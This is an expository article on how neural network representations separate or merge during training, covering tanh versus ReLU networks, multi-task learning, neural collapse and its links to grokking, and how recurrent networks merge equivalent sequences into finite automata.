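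The broad split comes first because of the data. In the four-item example, this happens only if two items from the same kingdom share more properties than two items from different kingdoms. Saxe and colleagues proved that when data are generated by random mutation along an evolutionary tree, broader distinctions have larger singular values. They also constructed hierarchies in which related categories are strongly dissimilar. In these hierarchies, finer distinctions have larger singular values and the network learns them earlier.

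Some distinctions are too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of Kₒ objects that share K_f features, hidden among Nₒ objects and N_f features. A feature of the category occurs with probability p in its members, and background features occur with probability q. They define the category's coherence as

[(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f),

and find that the network does not learn the category if this is 1 or less. For 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 objects with 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, just enough for the network to pick it out.

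The first mode in the example gives all four items a large shared component, which doesn't separate them but does change the cosine between them. The cosine between canary and oak rises from 0 to about 0.77 near t = 1.4, then falls to 0.14, while the distance between them grows throughout. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, report something similar in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the hidden states of different tokens become nearly parallel and the outputs become repetitive. Both effects also occur early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

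A shared component could explain the parallel vectors, but Gopalani and Hu identify a different bottleneck, the slow learning of attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a transformer uses. Intervening directly on attention significantly changed both the length of the plateau and the degree of collapse. The two-factor equation does not include attention, so the times it gives don't apply to transformers.

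### The activation function

In a linear network, the targets and inputs determine which differences grow. A nonlinear activation can preserve or amplify other differences, including differences between inputs with the same label. Alleman and colleagues studied this effect in networks with one hidden layer. They drew four random cluster centres, assigned two to each label, and trained the networks on noisy samples from the clusters. In the main experiments they fixed the output weights at 1 or −1 and trained only the weights into the hidden layer.

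Tanh networks arranged the clusters mainly by label, while ReLU networks kept much more of the arrangement of the inputs. Both learned the required classification. Over training, groupings that the networks had not been trained to distinguish became easier to decode from the ReLU representations and harder to decode from the tanh ones. One such grouping put one cluster from each class against the other two.

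The reason lies in the update for a single hidden unit. If w is its vector of input weights and f its activation function, then

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ,

where εᵢ is the output error on input i times the unit's output weight. Consider two orthogonal inputs of equal length with the same label and the same error, and a unit for which w · x₁ = 2 and w · x₂ = −0.5. For ReLU, the slope f′ is 1 at the first value and 0 at the second. Only x₁ changes the weights, so a unit that should respond to this label comes to prefer x₁ even more. For tanh, the slopes are 0.07 and 0.79. The update now counts x₂ about eleven times as much as x₁, and the unit's preference shrinks. Across many units, the first process keeps same-label clusters apart and the second brings them together.

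Unlike ReLU, tanh levels off on both sides and is nearly linear around zero. To find out which difference matters more, Alleman and colleagues tested a ReLU that stops rising at 1. Networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, even though it still has a kink at zero. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. Levelling off on both sides is therefore the main cause of the difference between tanh and ReLU networks.

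The difference between tanh and ReLU networks depends on the task. When the clusters formed an exclusive-or problem, neither kind of network could arrange its single hidden layer by label. When the classes were even slightly linearly separable, tanh networks largely discarded the arrangement of the inputs, while ReLU networks moved away from it gradually as separability increased. Adding enough noise to the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

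Alleman and colleagues found the same qualitative contrast in the last layers of networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers. They also found it, though its size varied, in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. These were trained on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with the ten classes grouped into five labels. These results are another reason to doubt that two effective learning rates can stand in for an architecture, at least when there are more than two inputs.

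### Several tasks on the same inputs

Two inputs can require the same output on one task and different outputs on another. A network that has to solve both tasks from the same layer must then represent the two inputs differently in that layer. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) asked how many tasks a network must solve before it has to represent the full position of a hidden point.

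In this setup, a point x* lies in a space with D dimensions. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, which a fixed random nonlinear network has scrambled. Each task is to determine which side of a straight boundary x* lies on. The theorem requires at least D tasks, boundaries that together constrain every direction, and some noise. Any system that gives the correct probabilities for all tasks must then encode the best estimate of x*. If the output function is sigmoid-shaped, a linear decoder can read that estimate, at least approximately, from the system's internal state.

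The proof converts probabilities into distances. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.2 and the network has seen one measurement. If the estimate lies 0.1 from a boundary, the probability that the point is on the same side as the estimate is 69%. At a distance of 0.4, it is 98%. We can therefore calculate the distance from the probability, and in two dimensions the distances to two non-parallel boundary lines determine the estimate.

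This also explains why the theorem needs noise. Without noise, both answers would be 100%, so two points on the same side of every boundary would have identical targets, and nothing in the tasks would keep their representations from merging. Noise gives the two points different best predictions despite their identical labels. If all the boundaries were parallel, points that differ only along them would form agreeing pairs even with noise.

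Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a two-dimensional version and then fitted a linear decoder to recover x*. When they fitted the decoder on three quadrants of the space and tested it on the fourth, the median r² across five networks was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they included all four. The small gap suggests that the layout continues smoothly into the quadrant left out of the decoder's fit. The recurrent networks had trained on all four quadrants, so the test does not show that they would extend the layout to a quadrant left out of their own training.

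Linear decodability does not fully determine the distances between representations, because stretching one coordinate a hundredfold leaves a representation linearly decodable. According to the theorem, the coordinates become orthogonal when there are many more tasks than dimensions and the boundaries are random. The theorem describes only the optimum, which gradient descent may not reach.

### New cities that stay off the map

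A network can organise its representations well and still fail to place new inputs among them. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data identified each city by a random number and gave the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether two line segments cross, but it included no coordinates.

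Models arranged the same cities differently depending on the training task. Training on distance alone produced thread-like structures, angle produced a two-dimensional sheet, and compass direction produced separate clusters. Coordinates were still linearly decodable from most of these models. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map.

One task, answering segment-crossing questions, stalled when trained alone, with high loss and near-chance accuracy. The model learned it when it also trained on any one of the other tasks. Park speculates that the other task supplies coordinates that the crossing task can use. The saddle equations suggest the same explanation, in which a decoder for crossings receives a useful gradient as soon as another task has separated the cities.

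Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 questions about them from a single task. The training data also included some of the original questions, to limit forgetting. Fine-tuning on angles let the model use the new cities to a significant degree in all the other tasks, while fine-tuning on distances let it use them only for distances.

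Next, Park tried all 21 pairs of tasks, with four runs each. Park expected each pair to do as well on every task as the better of its two members, but pairs that included the distance task did worse. Park calls distance a divergent task because training on it alone produces representations unlike those from the other tasks.

Park fitted a linear decoder for coordinates on 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large with the distance task in fine-tuning as without it. In a visualised example, the new cities lay off the surface formed by the old ones. A model that saw Atlantis from the start of training placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others, so their location in an empty ocean was not the cause.

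Lack of information is also an unlikely cause. On a flat map, the distances to three known cities that aren't on one line determine a position. The distance questions therefore contain enough information to place each Atlantis city correctly, but training produced another way to answer them. Park hypothesizes that updates from a divergent task act along directions that the other tasks don't use. The experiment does not test this mechanism, and Park describes the findings as correlational. They also come from only one divergent task and from models with six layers of 128 units, so it is unclear whether large language models treat new facts the same way.

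### Repulsion written into the loss

In all these cases, representations separate only because the targets require it. Contrastive losses act on the representations directly. They pull together the representations of two related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and push apart those of unrelated inputs. For input i with partner j, a common form is

L = −log( e^(hᵢ·hⱼ) / Σₖ e^(hᵢ·hₖ) ),

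where k runs over the partner and the unrelated inputs. Its gradient with respect to hᵢ is −hⱼ + Σₖ pₖhₖ, where pₖ is the softmax probability for input k. This is the pull and push of cross-entropy, with the representations of other inputs in place of the class vectors.

Without repulsion, an encoder that maps every input to the same vector has the lowest possible loss. For a linear encoder W with the attraction loss ½‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖², gradient flow gives dW/dt = −WC, where C is the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ over all related pairs. If the differences between related inputs span the input space, W shrinks to zero and all inputs merge, which is called total collapse. Otherwise, the encoder keeps its initial response to directions orthogonal to every difference. The risk of collapse therefore depends on how related inputs differ, and methods without repulsion need another safeguard, such as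 a penalty on representations that vary too little across inputs.

The collapsed state is still a stationary point when there is repulsion. If all representations are equal, the average Σₖ pₖhₖ equals hⱼ, so the pull and push cancel. But repulsion makes the state unstable, like the saddle at a = b = 0, because small differences grow if partners share them and unrelated inputs don't.

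## Why inputs with the same label collapse together, and what survives

An image classifier trained well past the point of fitting its data ends up with roughly one vector per class, so different classes stay apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) discovered this state and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven data sets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination of architecture and data set. They trained every network to minimise cross-entropy with weight decay for 300 or 350 epochs, then analysed the one with the lowest final test error for each combination.

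### Four properties of the collapsed state

Take C classes of equal size. Let μ_c be the mean representation of class c in the last hidden layer, μ_G the mean over all classes, and w_c the decoder's row of weights for class c. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training inputs. As training continues, Papyan and colleagues observe four trends:

- **Variability collapse (NC1).** Σ_W goes to zero, so every representation approaches its class mean.
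- **Even spacing (NC2).** The centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- **Self-duality (NC3).** The decoder's rows become proportional to the centred class means, with the same factor for every class.
- **Nearest class centre (NC4).** The network assigns an input to the class whose mean is closest to the input's representation.

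The cosine in the second property is the lowest possible. If C unit vectors all have cosine q with one another, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. This can't be negative, so q is at least −1/(C − 1). So three class means end up 120° apart, and ten end up about 96° apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

How to measure the first property is less settled. The variance ratio, which divides within-class variance by between-class variance, includes differences in every direction. A common alternative is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, C is the number of classes and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. This measure ignores within-class differences at right angles to the centred class means. With ten classes, the centred means span at most nine dimensions, so in a layer of 512 units the measure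 can reach zero while same-class representations still differ in the other 503 dimensions.

### Why free vectors collapse

Suppose the representations are free vectors learned jointly with the decoder W, with a penalty of ½λ‖h‖² on each representation and ½λ‖W‖² on the decoder. For any fixed decoder, all members of a class have the same loss as a function of their representation. The penalty makes this function strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and all members of the class must share one representation at the optimum. This holds for both squared error and cross-entropy.

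The spacing of the classes follows from the symmetry of the targets. Take squared error with one vector per class, stack these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, and let the output have a bias without a penalty. The bias supplies the average target, so the product Z = WM only has to match I − 11ᵀ/C, where 1 is the vector of ones. This matrix has C − 1 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 0. The cheapest way to produce a given Z costs λ times the sum of its singular values. At the optimum, the penalty therefore lowers each nonzero singular value by λ and leaves the directions alone:

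Z = (1 − λ)(I − 11ᵀ/C).

The objective is lowest when W and M contribute equally, which makes MᵀM equal to Z. The diagonal entries of Z are equal, so all class vectors have the same length, and the off-diagonal entries make the cosine between any two of them −1/(C − 1). The equal contributions also align the decoder's rows with the class vectors.

To see how training gets there, write the gradient flow for one representation with target y and output bias b:

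dh/dt = −Wᵀ(Wh + b − y) − λh.

Subtract the equations of two inputs from the same class. The target and the bias cancel, and the difference D between the two representations obeys

dD/dt = −(WᵀW + λI)D.

Taking the inner product with D gives

d/dt ½‖D‖² = −‖WD‖² − λ‖D‖²,

so the distance at time t is at most e^(−λt) times the initial distance. This holds even while the decoder is changing, because both inputs use the same W at every moment.

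The first term quickly closes the part of the gap that affects the predictions. Only the penalty acts along flat directions, where WD is zero, and it works much more slowly. With the earlier frozen decoder v = (0.2, 0.1) and λ = 0.001, the part of the gap along v halves every 14 units of time, while the flat part halves every 693. The penalty lowers the final predictions only from 1 to 0.98.

### Weight decay on actual weights

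In practice, weight decay shrinks weights, not representations. Suppose the last hidden layer is linear, so that h = Vz, where z is the output of the layer below. The loss then contributes exactly the same amount to the rate of change of WᵀW as to that of VVᵀ. It drops out of the difference, which leaves

d/dt (WᵀW − VVᵀ) = −2λ(WᵀW − VVᵀ).

Without weight decay, this difference is conserved, like A_high in the two-point theory, and the network permanently keeps a trace of its initial weights. Weight decay makes the trace fade at the rate 2λ.

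Once the two layers are balanced, with WᵀW = VVᵀ, inputs with the same logits must have the same representation. The balance makes every column of V a combination of the decoder's rows, so every representation Vz is also such a combination and has no component in a flat direction. If fitting the data has given two inputs the same logits, the difference D between their representations satisfies WD = 0. Since D has no component in a flat direction either, it must be zero.

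Jacot and colleagues (2025) used this balance to prove that collapse occurs in wide networks. Sakamoto and Sato (2025) used the same argument in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* to study how long collapse takes.

### Collapse without weight decay

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) show in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* that collapse can occur without free vectors or weight decay. Their network has one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, and it trains by gradient flow on cross-entropy or a similar loss. The initial weights must be very small, and each hidden unit's input and output weights must start with equal lengths. The inputs must also be orthogonally separable, meaning that any two have a positive inner product if their labels match and a negative one if they differ.

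In the two-class case, the proof has two phases. While the weights are tiny, all outputs are close to zero, and the units change direction but hardly grow. A unit with a positive output weight turns toward the average input of the positive class, unless it becomes inactive on every input and stops learning. Because inputs from different classes have negative inner products, a unit aligned with one class is inactive on the other. The two classes then use different hidden units, which makes their representations orthogonal.

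From then on, the units of each class act linearly on that class's inputs, so training splits into two separate linear networks. Cross-entropy has no finite optimum, so the weights keep growing. Their direction converges, however, and each class's input weights approach a matrix of rank one, s·ugᵀ. Here s is a scale, g is a unit vector in the hidden layer, and u is the class's max-margin direction, the unit vector whose smallest inner product with the class's inputs is as large as possible. Relative to the overall size of the weights, the representation of x becomes

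h(x) = s(u · x)g.

All representations of a class therefore point along g, but their lengths are proportional to u · x and may differ. For example, a class with the inputs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) has the max-margin direction (1, 1)/√2, and the three inner products are 2.12, 2.12 and 4.24. The representations of the first two inputs reach the same limit, while the third is twice as long. If the other class is the mirror image of this one, the variance ratio settles at 0.25, even though the cosine between any two representations in a class goes to 1. The Euclidean distance from the third representation to the other two grows without bound because the weights do.

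The assumptions become much stricter with more than two classes. Min and colleagues then need a stronger form of separability, which for ten classes implies that any two inputs with the same label have a cosine similarity of at least 0.73, even if all inputs have the same length. Every hidden unit must also start reasonably well aligned with one of the classes. Min and colleagues believe the stronger separability condition is unnecessary in practice, but have no proof.

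One experiment used the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, which are roughly orthogonally separable once the average image is subtracted. Three principal components approximated the trained network's representations with a relative error of 0.2%, compared with 61% for the images themselves. Another experiment, in a modified ResNet-18, applied RMSNorm, which gives every vector the same root-mean-square size, before the final ReLU classifier. This noticeably strengthened the collapse, as expected if the remaining differences are mainly in length.

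### How long collapse takes

Rupa trained networks with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then switched to squared error, varying one setting at a time and recording the epoch when the variance ratio fell below 0.01. The table gives results for fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, with three runs per row. The default network has five hidden layers of 512 units and uses a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Epoch counts include the cross-entropy phase.

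| Setting | Epoch of collapse | Mean length of representations at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 10⁻⁵ | 380 ± 50 | 1.04 |
| Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 290 ± 10 | 0.98 |
| Weight decay 10⁻⁴ | 297 ± 12 | 1.08 |
| Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | no collapse | – |
| 128 units per layer | 383 ± 15 | 1.24 |
| 1,024 units per layer | 257 ± 12 | 1.08 |
| Seven hidden layers | 340 ± 10 | 1.11 |

These times don't follow the simple equations. Reducing weight decay from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ lengthened the squared-error phase only from about 97 epochs to 180, but it would have become ten times as long if weight decay alone set the pace. With the strongest weight decay, which should have produced the fastest merger, the variance ratio stalled at about 0.03. One possible reason is that the networks were trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient of the penalty together with that of the loss, so the rate λ from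 gradient flow need not apply.

Rupa's results don't clearly support its conclusion that networks of intermediate depth collapse fastest. Networks with three hidden layers collapsed at epoch 250 ± 35, earlier than those with two, five or seven, but this overlaps with the 273 ± 67 for two layers. The networks with two and three layers also only had to reach a variance ratio of 0.05, an easier threshold than the deeper networks had to meet.

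The choice of activation function had a clearer effect. Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU got below 0.01, while those with tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, met only the looser criterion of 0.05. Networks with SiLU, another smooth function, levelled off around 0.05 even after 1,000 epochs of training with squared error.

Rupa focused on the mean length of the representations at collapse, which varied by only 6% across 12 runs with the five-layer network's data and activation function. To test whether this length triggers collapse, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 just before the switch to squared error, so that the mean lengths started at 4.9 or 48.7 instead of 16.2. All nine runs still collapsed, at average lengths between 1.05 and 1.10, and the average collapse times differed by only about 30 epochs. Training thus reaches this length as the representations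 collapse, but the length does not cause the collapse.

The free-vector calculation gives a length of √((C − 1)/C), or 0.95 for ten classes, which is close to the measured value. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation penalises only one vector per class. If it penalised the representation of each of the roughly 6,000 images in a class, the predicted length would be about nine times smaller. A ResNet-20 on the same digits collapsed at a length of 5.87. The calculation can't predict this difference because it doesn't include the architecture. Rupa also tried CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but the switch to squared error destabilised training, so all these results come from tasks with ten classes.

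### Slow collapse as an explanation of grokking

Liu and colleagues studied models learning addition and traced grokking, the late rise in accuracy on new questions, to the slow arrangement of the embeddings. Sakamoto and Sato propose a more general explanation, that this accuracy rises late because the representations of inputs in the same class take a long time to move close together.

Their argument starts with a bound on the test error. Rescale all representations so that the longest has length 1, and let V be the variance of one class's representations, measured over all possible inputs of that class. Let m be the component of the class mean along w_c − w_k, the direction that separates class c from a wrong class k. If m is positive, the probability that the network prefers k to c is at most

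1/(1 + m²/V).

With m = 0.5, the bound is 50% for V = 0.25 and 3.8% for V = 0.01. Summing this bound over all wrong classes bounds the class's total error, so a small variance guarantees a small error, provided the class means lie on the correct side. But a network could classify new inputs perfectly and still have a large V, because V counts variation in every direction, while only variation along w_c − w_k can change the comparison between c and k.

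Training affects V only indirectly, through the variance of the training examples. A second theorem bounds the gap between V and that variance. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in the class, but it grows with the product of the norms of the weight matrices, so it may be loose for a deep network.

For gradient descent with step size η and weight decay λ, the training loss takes at most on the order of 1/η steps to become small, and the rescaled within-class variance takes at most on the order of 1/(ηλ). Both step counts are multiplied by the logarithm of the required accuracy. Without that factor, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 give 1,000 and 100,000 steps. The long second phase is the time weight decay takes to balance the last two layers. The theorem guarantees collapse by the end of this phase but doesn't rule out earlier collapse, so it doesn't prove that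 collapse happens later than the drop in training loss.

The theorem also has demanding conditions. The first hidden layer needs at least as many units as there are training examples, no later layer may be wider than the one before it, and the last hidden layer must be linear. The other activation functions must be smooth with a slope that never gets close to zero, and the initial weights must meet a further condition. The proof uses squared error. Sakamoto and Sato note that the second phase, after the network has fitted the data, doesn't depend on the conditions on width, activation and initial weights.

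In a test of this account on MNIST, a four-layer ReLU network started with weights eight times their usual size. Early in training, the network separated the training images, but many unseen images lay on the wrong side of the boundary because each class was so spread out. By step 100,000, the training images of each class had nearly collapsed to a point, the unseen images had contracted too, and test accuracy was 88%. In repeated runs with several strengths of weight decay and five random seeds for each, within-class variance fell when test accuracy rose, not when training accuracy did. Both changes came sooner with stronger weight decay.

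The enlarged initial weights matter because, in the two-point theory, they leave agreeing inputs far apart when the loss reaches zero, so weight decay has a large gap to remove afterwards. The experiment supports the link between contraction and late generalisation. But weight decay changes the whole network, so the experiment can't show that the contraction caused the improvement. A rival account credits flat minima instead, and Han, Adilova and colleagues state this position in the title of their 2025 paper, *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not*.

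Sakamoto and Sato used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Their findings seem to conflict with a proof by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Rupa, that this form of weight decay prevents convergence to neural collapse. The two may be compatible, since a variance can fall a long way without converging to zero. This happened in Rupa's own small vision transformer, trained with AdamW, where the variance ratio levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021.

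### Finer classes inside a collapsed class

In the equation for D, the same matrix WᵀW + λI acts on every difference between representations within a class. All these differences therefore undergo the same linear transformation, however the decoder changes, and this transformation is invertible at every finite time. The class shrinks but keeps its internal arrangement, up to that transformation. Along a direction that stays flat, the transformation is multiplication by e^(−λt).

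A class might contain two kinds of image whose means are 1 apart, each with a spread of 0.1, while other classes are 10 away. If all differences within the class shrink by a factor of 100, the two kinds are then 0.01 apart, each with a spread of 0.001. The variance ratio falls by a factor of about 10,000, and most researchers would call the class collapsed. A clustering method applied within the class would still find the same two groups, because the gap between them remains ten times the spread.

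In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found this kind of structure in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five coarse labels until it collapsed by the usual measures. They tracked collapse with the pseudo-inverse measure and also computed the average squared distance between each pair of original classes. At the end of training, two dog images were still closer together on average than a dog image and an airplane image, although the network had been trained with the same label for both.

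To find out how much information remained, they tried to recover the ten classes without using the original training labels. For each coarse class, they reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that preserves neighbourhoods, and divided the result into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier on the original, full-dimensional representations, with the clusters as labels. It reached more than 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers did help the procedure by using the knowledge that each coarse class had two parts, and by matching clusters to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. Still, the classifier could not have been this accurate if the network had discarded the difference between dogs and airplanes.

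The structure appeared early and was still there after 1,000 epochs. At one stage the representations formed ten clusters, which later drew together into five. Yang and colleagues got a matching result from the opposite intervention, splitting each class at random into two labels. The representations first approached ten clusters instead of twenty, and traces of the ten remained at the end. Shared weights would produce this order because they move similar images together and separate them slowly.

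Similarity also limits what survives. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 official coarse classes of five related classes each. A ResNet-18 trained on the coarse labels mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept buses, pickup trucks and trains apart from the two-wheelers. With random groups instead, the classes within each group remained much more distinct. So coarse training preserves differences between images that are dissimilar by the network's measure, but it may lose the fine distinctions that a later task needs.

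The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. Yang and colleagues don't explain these differences.

They did prove a related result for a network with one hidden layer and four clusters of inputs, two per label. After a certain number of training steps, representations from the same cluster are much closer together than representations from different clusters with the same label. But the proof uses a loss with a constant slope, so no input ever reaches an optimum. The proof explains why finer classes first form separate groups, but not why those groups survive during collapse.

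Adding noise gives a more exact test of whether such groups have merged. Sakamoto and Sato add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the rescaled representations and show that the noisy result contains at most V/(2σ²) nats of information about the input beyond its label, where V is now the average over classes. Suppose the two kinds of image in a class lie 0.01 on either side of the class mean, so that V is about 0.0001. With σ = 0.1, at most 0.005 nats remain, whereas identifying the kind requires ln 2, or about 0.69. With σ = 0.001, the bound is 50 nats, which is too loose to rule out identifying the kind, and the two kinds are in fact 20 standard deviations apart.

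A decoder that reads representations with an error of 0.1 therefore cannot tell these two apart, but one with an error of 0.001 can. Training does not push the network's own decoder to amplify the difference, but a new classifier on the same representations can amplify it with larger weights.

### Test images and the question of cause

Papyan and colleagues claimed that collapse brings "better generalization performance" and greater robustness. Their evidence is that test error kept falling as collapse progressed. Longer training can lead to both, so their happening together doesn't establish that one causes the other.

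Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, confirmed the collapse on training images but reported that it did not extend to test images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), however, had found that collapse extends to both test images and new classes, and used this to explain why a trained network can learn a new class from a few examples.

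The disagreement may depend on how complete the collapse has to be. Any classifier that makes mistakes has some test images near the wrong class mean. Suppose ten classes have evenly spaced means, every test image lands exactly on one of them, and 7% land on a wrong one, spread equally among the other nine. The variance ratio for test images is then about 0.18, many times the threshold of 0.01 that Rupa used for training images. Test images can contract a great deal, enough to help with new classes, but they can't fully collapse while the network makes errors.

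Random labels provide a stronger argument that collapse alone does not cause generalisation. The free-vector model leaves out the inputs, so it predicts that a flexible network will collapse whatever the labels are. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2021) that supports this prediction. A network trained on random labels has nothing to learn that would apply to new images, so it can collapse on its training set and still do no better than chance on a test set.

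## How recurrent networks merge sequences with the same future

A classifier can collapse its training classes and still do no better than chance on new images, but when a recurrent network merges training sequences, the mergers can determine its outputs for sequences of every length. Van Rossem and Saxe studied such mergers with the streaming parity task, in which the network reads zeros and ones, one at a time, and has to output 0 if it has read an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. They trained a network on all 2,046 sequences of up to 10 symbols, and it then gave correct outputs on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

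### Equivalent sequences

Two sequences are equivalent for a task if they have the same target after every continuation, including the empty one. In the parity task, 11 and 0 are equivalent because both contain an even number of ones, and adding the same symbols to both keeps their parities equal. The sequences 1 and 0 are not equivalent because their targets differ. Every sequence therefore belongs to one of two classes, even or odd.

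Two sequences can have the same current target but not be equivalent, because the same later inputs can lead to different targets. Suppose the target is 1 when the number of ones so far is a multiple of three, and 0 otherwise. The target is 0 after both 1 and 11, but after one more 1 it is still 0 for the first sequence and becomes 1 for the second. This task has three classes of equivalent sequences, one for each remainder when the number of ones is divided by three.

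A finite automaton is the simplest machine that solves such tasks. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for every state and input symbol. Two states are enough for parity, since reading a 1 switches between them and reading a 0 changes nothing. The Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957 shows that a finite automaton can solve a task exactly when the task has finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Checking whether a sequence contains as many ones as zeros has infinitely many classes, one for each surplus of ones or zeros, so no finite automaton can do it for all lengths.

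### Reading an automaton from hidden vectors

A recurrent network computes its hidden vector hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) from the previous hidden vector and the new symbol xₜ, and it computes its output from hₜ alone. To extract an automaton, van Rossem and Saxe treat the hidden vector after each training sequence as a state. The map f determines the transitions, and the output layer determines the outputs. If all the vectors differ, the automaton is a tree that branches in two at every symbol and gives no output for sequences longer than 10 symbols. If the vector for the sequence 11 coincides with the vector for 0, that branch returns to an existing state.

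Such returns can make the network correct at every length. Suppose the network fits the training data and every sequence of length 10 shares its vector with some shorter sequence. The two sequences produce the same output, so they must have the same parity. Adding an eleventh symbol then gives the same vector as adding that symbol to the shorter sequence. The extended shorter sequence has at most 10 symbols and was a training example, so the output is correct for both. The same argument applies to the twelfth symbol and every later one.

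In practice the vectors only come close to each other. The experimenters counted two vectors as one state if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the representations. If each step enlarged such a gap by 1%, it would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. Correct outputs at length 10,000 therefore suggest that the trained recurrent map also keeps small differences from accumulating, which can't be shown by measuring distances on short sequences.

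Researchers have long extracted automata from recurrent networks. One method clusters the hidden vectors, but it requires choosing the number of states in advance. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoided this by building a tree from sample strings and merging two nodes if the network gave them the same output and the cosine of their hidden vectors was close enough to 1. They recovered faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of test languages with two symbols. They also found that continuing to train a network after it reached perfect accuracy made extraction easier, because its hidden states became more compressed.

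That finding agrees with the idea that states merge late in training, but it has other possible causes. Merrill and Tsilivis used AdamW with default settings, which normally include weight decay. Their networks also used tanh activations, which can level off at −1 or 1 and so leave only a finite number of possible hidden vectors. Neither cause explains the mergers in the parity network, which used ReLU, an activation with no upper limit, and was trained without weight decay, momentum or other regularisation.

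### Two sequences with N continuations

Van Rossem and Saxe adapted their two-point theory to this problem. Discrete symbols can't vary smoothly, so the adapted theory drops the linear encoder and treats the hidden vectors of two sequences, h₁ and h₂, as free vectors. Each continuation in the data gets its own decoder, a smooth map from the hidden vector to the network's output after that continuation. For example, the empty continuation, 0 and 1 give N = 3 decoders. In the actual network the decoders share recurrent weights, but the theory doesn't model this sharing.

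As before, each decoder is replaced with a linear approximation around the midpoint of the pair. The formula for the final distance keeps its form, with two new constants:

A_high = ‖dh(0)‖² − (Nτy/τh) · ⟨‖dyᵢ(0)‖²⟩ / ‖dh(0)‖²

A_low = √(Nτy/τh) · √⟨‖y*₂,ᵢ − y*₁,ᵢ‖²⟩

dh is the difference between the hidden vectors, dyᵢ is the difference between the two predictions after continuation i, and y*₁,ᵢ and y*₂,ᵢ are the corresponding targets. The angle brackets denote the average over the N continuations. The factor N appears because each decoder contributes 1/N of the average loss and so learns N times more slowly, while the hidden vectors receive gradients through all the decoders.

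As before, the pair merges if A_low = 0 and A_high < 0, but the targets must now be equal after all N continuations. A_high is the initial squared distance minus τy/τh times the sum of the gains over those continuations. Suppose the targets agree, the squared distance is 0.01, each gain is 0.004 and the learning rates are equal. With one continuation, A_high is 0.006, so the pair stops at that squared distance. With three, A_high is −0.002 and the pair merges. More continuations move the hidden vectors closer together before the decoders become flat.

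### A rough condition for merger

Neither the initial distance nor the gains are known before training, so the study estimates them from the length of the sequences. Let G be the average factor by which one application of the recurrent map multiplies squared distances at the start, and assume that G is below 1. Let m be the length of the shorter of the two sequences and n the length of the shortest continuation. If the initial squared distance is roughly aGᵐ and the average gain roughly bGⁿ, with constants a and b, then A_high < 0 means

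aGᵐ < (Nτy/τh) · bGⁿ.

Dividing by Gᵐ and collecting the constants in C = aτh/(bτy) gives

C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The architecture determines C, which is unknown. The condition applies only to agreeing pairs and yields three predictions:

- Two sequences merge only if their targets agree after every continuation in the data.
- Longer sequences merge more readily than shorter ones.
- Mergers begin only when there is enough data and the initial weights are small enough.

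For example, suppose C = 5,000 and n = 0, since the target immediately after each sequence is in the training data. With N = 7 and G = 0.25, the right-hand side is 1,792 at length 4 and 7,168 at length 5, so mergers begin at length 5. They begin at length 10 if G is 0.5 instead, and at length 7 if G stays at 0.25 but there is only one continuation (N = 1).

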